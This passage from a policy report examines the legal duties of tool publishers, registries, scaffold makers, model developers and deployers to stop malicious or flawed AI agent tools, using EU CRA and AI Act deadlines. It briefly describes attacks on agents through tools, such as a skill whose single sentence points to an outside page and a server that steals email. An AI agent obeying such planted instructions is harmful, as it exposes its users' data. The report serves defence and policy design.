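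Ding and colleagues' design should help when an attacker replaces an honest publisher's software. It helps less when the publisher is the attacker, because the publisher helps decide which software counts as acceptable. It also doesn't cover malicious programs on the user's own computer, such as `postmark-mcp`.

For a local package like that, it is best to put the expiry date on the credential. If Postmark's credentials had lasted an hour and Postmark had stopped renewing them, the theft would have ended within an hour after that, even on a forgotten laptop whose scaffold didn't check any list. At Koi's rates, at most 125 to 625 more emails would have been stolen. With 24-hour credentials, the theft could have continued for a full day, which is longer than the nine-hour delay in the earlier example.

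Expiring permissions have two weaknesses. If they renew automatically without a check, a malicious tool keeps its access as easily as a safe one. And if the renewal service is down for longer than a permission lasts, every agent stops, including those using safe tools. Renewing an hour-long permission after 30 minutes leaves only half an hour to repair the service.

Permission that expires therefore seems worth the trouble for tools that handle mail, money or customer records, where *h* is high. A saved block list is probably enough for a tool that only formats text.

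## Who has a duty to act

Registries and scaffold makers can stop many dangerous tools within hours, but the law rarely requires them to. This table gives the firmest legal deadline that each party faced in early December 2026:

| Party | Deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 24 hours for a first report, 72 hours for a fuller one | Attackers exploit a flaw in a commercial product on the EU market, or a severe security incident affects it |
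| Registry | Usually none | – |
| Scaffold maker | The same as for publishers | The same events in the scaffold itself |
| Model developer | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the largest models |
| Deployer | 72 hours in the EU | A breach of personal data |

These deadlines are all for telling somebody about a danger, so a party can meet every one of them while agents keep using the tool.

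### Publishers

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), is the EU's security law for software and connected devices. It places most duties on the manufacturer, the company that develops a product and markets it under its own name. Letterbox is the manufacturer of the mail tool. Manufacturers have had to report some security problems since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

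They must report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker has used against somebody, according to reliable evidence. The other is a severe incident, which includes any event that puts malicious code into the product or its users' systems, or could do so. Suppose an attacker takes over Letterbox's npm account and publishes a version that steals passwords, and Letterbox realises this at 09:00 on a Monday. Its deadlines are:

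| Deadline | What Letterbox must send |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:00 | An early warning, saying whether it suspects a malicious act |
| Thursday, 09:00 | An initial assessment, with any steps that users can take |
| One month after the second notice | A full report on the cause and the response |

For an exploited flaw, the last report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reporting rules set no deadline for the fix itself.

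The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the authorities that enforce the Act are expected to look to it. According to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security company's reading of the guidance, the reporting deadline starts to run when the manufacturer has made a first assessment and is reasonably certain that the event has happened. A new CVE record for a component is not enough. The manufacturer has to check whether its product contains the faulty code, whether an attacker can reach it, and whether somebody is exploiting it there. The `mcp-remote` flaw would not have required a report when JFrog published it, despite its high severity score, because nobody knew of an attack.

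The manufacturer must also inform the users affected, where appropriate in a form that software can read. This notice may help the accounting firm more than the report to the authorities does, because a scaffold could act on a software-readable notice automatically. The European Union sets no deadline in hours for informing users. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national response team that received the report may tell them instead.

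Even 24 hours is slow for this kind of danger. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 two and a half hours after their upload. The duty also depends on an honest publisher, and whoever published `postmark-mcp` would have had to report their own theft.

#### Whether an agent tool is a product

The Act covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, including some free ones. It fits some agent tools much better than others. The answers below apply the rules to cases they don't mention, so a court might disagree with the uncertain ones.

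| Tool | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A package that Letterbox sells | Yes | The customer installs it, and Letterbox charges for it |
| A free package that works only with a paid Letterbox account | Probably | It helps to sell another service |
| A volunteer's free MCP server on GitHub | No | Nobody makes money from it |
| Hosted Letterbox, used on its own | Usually not | The customer never installs it |
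| Letterbox's own servers, if the package needs them | Yes | They count as part of the package |
| A skill made only of written instructions | Probably not | It contains no computer code |

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that a free open-source tool can still count as commercial if it makes money for another product, or if users must hand over personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility. A donation link doesn't normally make a tool commercial. If a tool is covered, the people who control its releases are responsible, so a programmer who contributed one fix has no duty to report anything.

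Orrick reports that software running remotely regularly falls outside the Act. Remote processing that belongs to an installed product is an exception. According to Schutzwerk, the product must need the processing for at least one function, and the manufacturer must have developed the software or had it developed. If Letterbox's package sends every message through Letterbox's servers, the Act covers those servers for customers who installed the package, but probably not for customers who only connected to the web address.

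Customers also can't pin a hosted service to a fixed version or inspect it. Asana's faulty MCP server would probably have fallen outside the Act because it was hosted. NIS 2, a separate EU law on network security, applies to medium-sized and large cloud companies, but a small company with a popular remote tool could fall outside both laws.

Skills are harder still to classify, because the European Union's definition of software requires computer code. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* describes source code as instructions in a programming language. A skill written in ordinary English doesn't seem to qualify, although an agent may follow it much as a computer follows a program. Adding one short script would give the skill some code. But it makes little sense for the law to depend on whether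 a skill includes a script, since AIR's `brand-landingpage` test needed only a sentence pointing to an outside page.

#### Whether the reporting platform works

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its platform for reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September, the day the duty to report them began. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes a web form in English. A manufacturer sends one report to the response team of the country where it makes its security decisions, and that team passes it to other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally gets a copy at once. A new user can file up to 20 reports before verification becomes compulsory, so it shouldn't delay a first warning.

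The first release has no interface for other programs to submit reports. Choosing the wrong country may also invalidate a report, and the manufacturer then has to send it again. This could be a problem for small publishers outside the EU. Under the Act, those with no representative, importer or distributor in the EU must report to the country where they have the most users, which is hard to work out because npm downloads are anonymous.

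The European Union's regulation lets anyone voluntarily report a flaw or an incident to a national team or to ENISA, but Markovic notes that the platform won't take these reports until a later phase. When an outsider reports an exploited flaw or a severe incident, the national team must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. This works well if somebody has hijacked Letterbox, but if Letterbox itself is doing the stealing, the team would be alerting it to the investigation.

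### Registries

A registry that only hosts software has few duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The European Union states that hosting products on open repositories, including package managers, does not in itself count as supplying them. A registry becomes a distributor only if it supplies software as a commercial activity. From December 2027, a distributor that has reason to believe a product breaks the security requirements must stop supplying it until it complies. If the product poses a significant risk, the distributor must also tell the manufacturer and the authorities without undue delay.

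A marketplace that takes a share of each plugin sale would probably be a distributor. A free marketplace attached to a paid scaffold is harder to classify, because its owner earns money from the scaffold but not directly from the listings.

Non-profit registries might instead be open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The Act counts hosting as support. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must report exploited flaws to the extent that it helps develop the software, and it must report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. It can't be fined for breaking these rules. According to Orrick, a company that offers paid and free versions of a tool also has only a steward's duties for the free version.

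Official material is slightly unclear about when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists their duty alongside that of manufacturers and gives no separate date, while ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the platform "once applicable". Markovic gives the date as 11 December 2027. That fits the Act, which sets an earlier start date for the article on manufacturers' reports but not for the one on stewards.

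Beyond the law, registries have their own policies, but these promise little. PyPI usually responds within hours but does not commit to doing so, and the official MCP Registry leaves flawed servers listed.

### Scaffold makers

A commercial scaffold that people install is a product under the CRA, so its maker has to report exploited flaws and severe incidents in it. If the same company runs the model the scaffold uses, the model service may count as part of the product, since the scaffold can't work without it.

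From December 2027, the Act also requires manufacturers to take care that third-party components, including free ones, don't endanger the product. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainer, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. Maintainers who now receive far more reports than they can handle would probably welcome the fixes.

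A scaffold maker's duties depend heavily on whether a tool counts as a component of the scaffold. The European Union describes components as something manufacturers integrate during design and development. A mail tool built into the scaffold fits, but Letterbox probably doesn't, because the accounting firm connected it later. If so, the scaffold maker could comply fully while its product kept calling a tool known to be malicious. A plugin that the scaffold recommends during installation falls between the two, and guidance on such cases would be useful.

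If a product doesn't meet the Act's security requirements, its manufacturer will have to correct it immediately, or withdraw or recall it as appropriate. In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, and recalling it means trying to get it back from users. For software, a recall would presumably mean removing or disabling installed copies. National authorities will be able to order a withdrawal or recall. In exceptional cases the Commission can step in, for example if attackers are exploiting a widely used product and its manufacturer offers no patch.

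According to Schutzwerk, most of these duties don't apply to products on the market before 11 December 2027 unless they are substantially changed later. But the reporting duty already covers older products, and it continues even after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Google's decision not to fix Plugin4Shell in Gemini CLI therefore probably breaks no CRA rule today, although Google might have to report an attack that used the flaw.

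Some makers have promised more than the law requires. Microsoft, for example, aims to respond to reports about VS Code extensions within one business day, but this target is voluntary and the company could withdraw it.

### Model developers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. An agent that sends payment reminders wouldn't normally qualify. A recruitment agent would, and three of the Act's rules could then affect its tools:

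- If the provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- The provider and any company that supplies tools or services for the system must have a written agreement on the information and technical help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.
- The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

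The second rule is the most useful one here. A provider could use the agreement to require a mail company to report an attack within hours and provide a way to cancel credentials. The exemption makes sense for volunteers, but it means the rule doesn't cover many MCP servers.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that they now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for others. The Commission may publish guidance on how the AI Act and the CRA fit together, which would help companies that fall under both.

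The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. A malicious tool could cause any of these, but most thefts of email from small firms would be hard to fit under this definition, except perhaps as breaches of privacy rights.

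American state laws cover even rarer events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Letterbox could steal from all its customers without coming near that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires anyone to withdraw a third-party tool.

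Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step requires a company to block a dangerous tool. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could in principle cover tools.

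### Deployers

The accounting firm's clearest duty comes from data protection law. If the firm operates in the EU and Letterbox has exposed personal data from the firm's mailbox, the firm must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the exposure, unless harm to the people concerned is unlikely. It must also tell those people if the risk to them is high. Letterbox handles the data on the firm's behalf, so Letterbox must tell the firm about the exposure without undue delay.

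Deployers of high-risk systems will have a stronger duty under the AI Act from December 2027. If they have reason to think that a system presents a serious risk, they will have to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. This is one of the few rules that require someone to stop using a system, though it applies to the whole system rather than to a single tool.

In the United States, CISA's patching directive binds only federal agencies. NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, but private firms do not have to follow NIST guidance unless a contract or another rule requires them to.

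A contract could fill some of these gaps if the firm pays for its tools. It might require Letterbox to report an attack within 24 hours, keep logs for six months and help cancel credentials. Free tools usually come with a licence that disclaims all liability. The EU's new product liability rules make manufacturers pay for damage caused by missing security updates, regardless of fault, but only individuals can claim. The firm would have to bear its own losses or sue on other grounds.

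### The case for giving the duty to whoever can act most cheaply

A well-known principle in the economics of law holds that the party able to prevent an accident at the lowest cost should be responsible for preventing it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in the 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Applied to agent tools, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once somebody has identified a dangerous tool, stopping it costs less than letting it continue.
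2. Some parties can stop it for much less than others.
3. The party with the lowest cost doesn't suffer most of the harm, so it may not act unless it has to.
4. The people who do suffer can't easily pay that party to act.
5. Giving it the duty doesn't cause larger losses elsewhere.

Therefore, the law should give that party the duty.

The first premise is usually true of tools that steal a little every day, but it is less likely to hold for an attack that finishes within minutes, like the theft from Cloudflare.

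An example with invented numbers shows how strong the second premise can be. Suppose 10,000 firms use a malicious version of Letterbox, and each needs an hour of staff time, at $50, to learn of the danger and remove the tool. If every firm did this, the total cost would be $500,000, but some will never hear of the danger. If five scaffold makers each spend 20 hours, at $100 an hour, checking the evidence and adding Letterbox to a block list, the total cost is $10,000 and they reach nearly all the firms.

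The third premise is only partly true. Microsoft built a block list for VS Code extensions without any law requiring it, presumably because malware in its marketplace damages its reputation. But reputation gives a company little reason to help when the tool came from someone else's registry.

As for the fourth, a bank can buy a gateway or negotiate a contract with its scaffold's maker, but a programmer working alone can't. The people who run npm don't know who that programmer is.

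Most objections are to the fifth premise. One difficulty is that a scaffold maker can easily block Letterbox once it knows that Letterbox is stealing mail, but finding this out may take a great deal of work. A duty to detect every malicious tool would therefore be unreasonable, but a duty to act on good evidence is far less demanding. It would resemble the CRA's rule that the time limit starts with reasonable certainty.

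The argument then gives each party a different job:

| Party | What it can do most cheaply | When the duty would start |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Repair a flaw, or switch off its own hosted service | When it learns of the danger |
| Registry | Stop new installations with a reversible quarantine | When it receives a credible report |
| Scaffold maker | Stop installed copies and calls to remote tools | When a trusted record names the tool |
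| Model developer | Refuse connections that its own machines make | When a trusted record names the tool |
| Deployer | Cancel its own credentials and repair the damage | When it receives a notice |

The scaffold maker's duty would be the largest change from current law. It would also fill the widest gap, because it would cover volunteers' tools, remote services and written skills, which mostly fall outside the CRA. The company that issued a tool's credential should also have a duty. Postmark, for example, could have stopped even the forgotten copies of `postmark-mcp`.

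If the law made scaffold makers responsible for everything, a deployer might connect any tool it liked and rely on others to catch the dangerous ones. Keeping deployers responsible for their own credentials and for how much access they give each tool would limit this risk.

#### Volunteers cannot run an emergency desk

Someone who maintains a free MCP server in the evenings can't promise to answer within 24 hours. Round-the-clock cover takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, even before allowing for holidays. If the law required a reply within 24 hours, many volunteers would stop publishing, and users would lose good tools as well as neglected ones.

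The objection holds for volunteers, and the CRA largely reflects this. The Act excludes individuals who give software away, and small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. But an exempt volunteer's tool can still be dangerous, so another party has to act when the volunteer is unavailable. A registry could ask publishers to agree, when they first upload a tool, that it may quarantine the tool if it receives a credible report and they don't reply within a few hours. The volunteer would not have to do anything more unless something went wrong.

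Registries as thinly staffed as PyPI can make the same objection. A legal deadline without funding would probably lead them to automate their decisions or accept fewer tools. Companies that build paid products on free registries should pay for some of this work, because they benefit most from it.

#### Scaffold makers would gain power over rivals' tools

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all make scaffolds and also offer models or services that compete with other people's tools. A duty to block dangerous tools would give each of them an official reason to switch off a competitor's product. Even a genuine security rule can block rivals. For example, VS Code blocks the Claude and Codex agents by default in companies with Copilot settings.

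A duty could also make honest companies too cautious. If a scaffold maker has to pay for every theft it fails to stop but pays nothing for wrongly blocking a tool, it will block tools on weak evidence. Small publishers would suffer most, because few people would notice that their tools were blocked.

This seems the most serious objection, but it is more about who decides to block a tool than who enforces the block. The scaffold maker could have a duty to enforce a list of blocked tools kept by an independent body, without the power to decide what goes on it. It could still block a tool on its own in an emergency, but the block would expire after perhaps 72 hours unless the independent body confirmed it. Each entry on the list would need a public reason and a quick right of appeal. Under these rules, Microsoft would have had to hear from the developer of Material Theme within days, whereas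 it took two weeks to restore the theme.

#### Only the deployer knows what stopping would break

A scaffold maker can't know whether a central block will interrupt the accounting firm's agent halfway through its supplier payments, or a hospital's agent during a far more serious task. On this view, outsiders should warn the deployer and let it decide.

If a warning comes out just before a weekend, however, many deployers won't be there to decide. A default block with an exception for prepared deployers would solve most of this problem. A firm could configure its scaffold in advance with which tasks to finish and whom to call, and accept responsibility if it chose to keep a tool running.

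The exception should be narrower for malware than for flaws. If Letterbox is stealing mail, keeping Letterbox puts the firm's customers at risk because their messages are in the mailbox, and they never agreed to that risk.

### A shared coordinator

Someone who discovers a malicious tool today may have to tell npm, several marketplaces, four or five scaffold makers and whichever company issued the tool's credentials. Each will check the evidence again, and any of them may fail to reply. A shared coordinator could check it once and publish a decision for all of them. Four existing arrangements could be the basis for one:

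| Basis | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA and the national response teams | Publishers have a legal duty to report to them | Many agent tools fall outside the CRA |
| The CVE programme | Security companies everywhere already use its identifiers | Its rules exclude deliberately malicious code |
| The Open Source Security Foundation's malware collection | It already publishes machine-readable records of malicious packages | It has no standard names for skills or hosted servers |
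| A joint block list run by scaffold makers | Its members can stop the calls themselves | They would be judging their competitors |

ENISA has the strongest legal position. A national team can inform the public about a severe incident after consulting the manufacturer, or require the manufacturer to do so. But the European Union designed the platform partly to keep information confidential. Authorities share details of an unfixed flaw only with those who need to know, and ENISA adds a flaw to its public database once a fix or workaround exists and the manufacturer agrees. These rules work much better for an honest publisher's mistake than for a malicious tool, which will never have a fix.

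The CVE programme would have to change its basic purpose to cover malware. That would be a lot to ask while its members are struggling with the volume of ordinary vulnerabilities.

The malware collection looks like the better starting point, since it needs only new naming rules and more staff. It could accept reports about skills and hosted servers, publish a record within hours, and, as PyPI does, use trusted researchers to confirm urgent cases at night. Scaffold makers would pay for it and agree to check its records before each call. They would have seats on its board, but not a majority.

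ENISA could then pass on reports of hijacked products and handle publishers that refuse to cooperate. It would also give the coordinator some legal backing in the EU, which a voluntary group lacks. Other governments might want the same influence over the list, and some would probably ask for tools to be banned for political reasons. The coordinator could refuse such requests more easily if the list were limited to theft, sabotage and similar technical harm, with evidence that outsiders can check.

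A single coordinator would also be a tempting target, because an attacker who broke into it could disconnect thousands of good tools at once or remove a bad one from the list. Requiring two organisations to sign each entry would make this harder but add some delay. A scaffold could also wait for a person to review any update that would suddenly block hundreds of popular tools.
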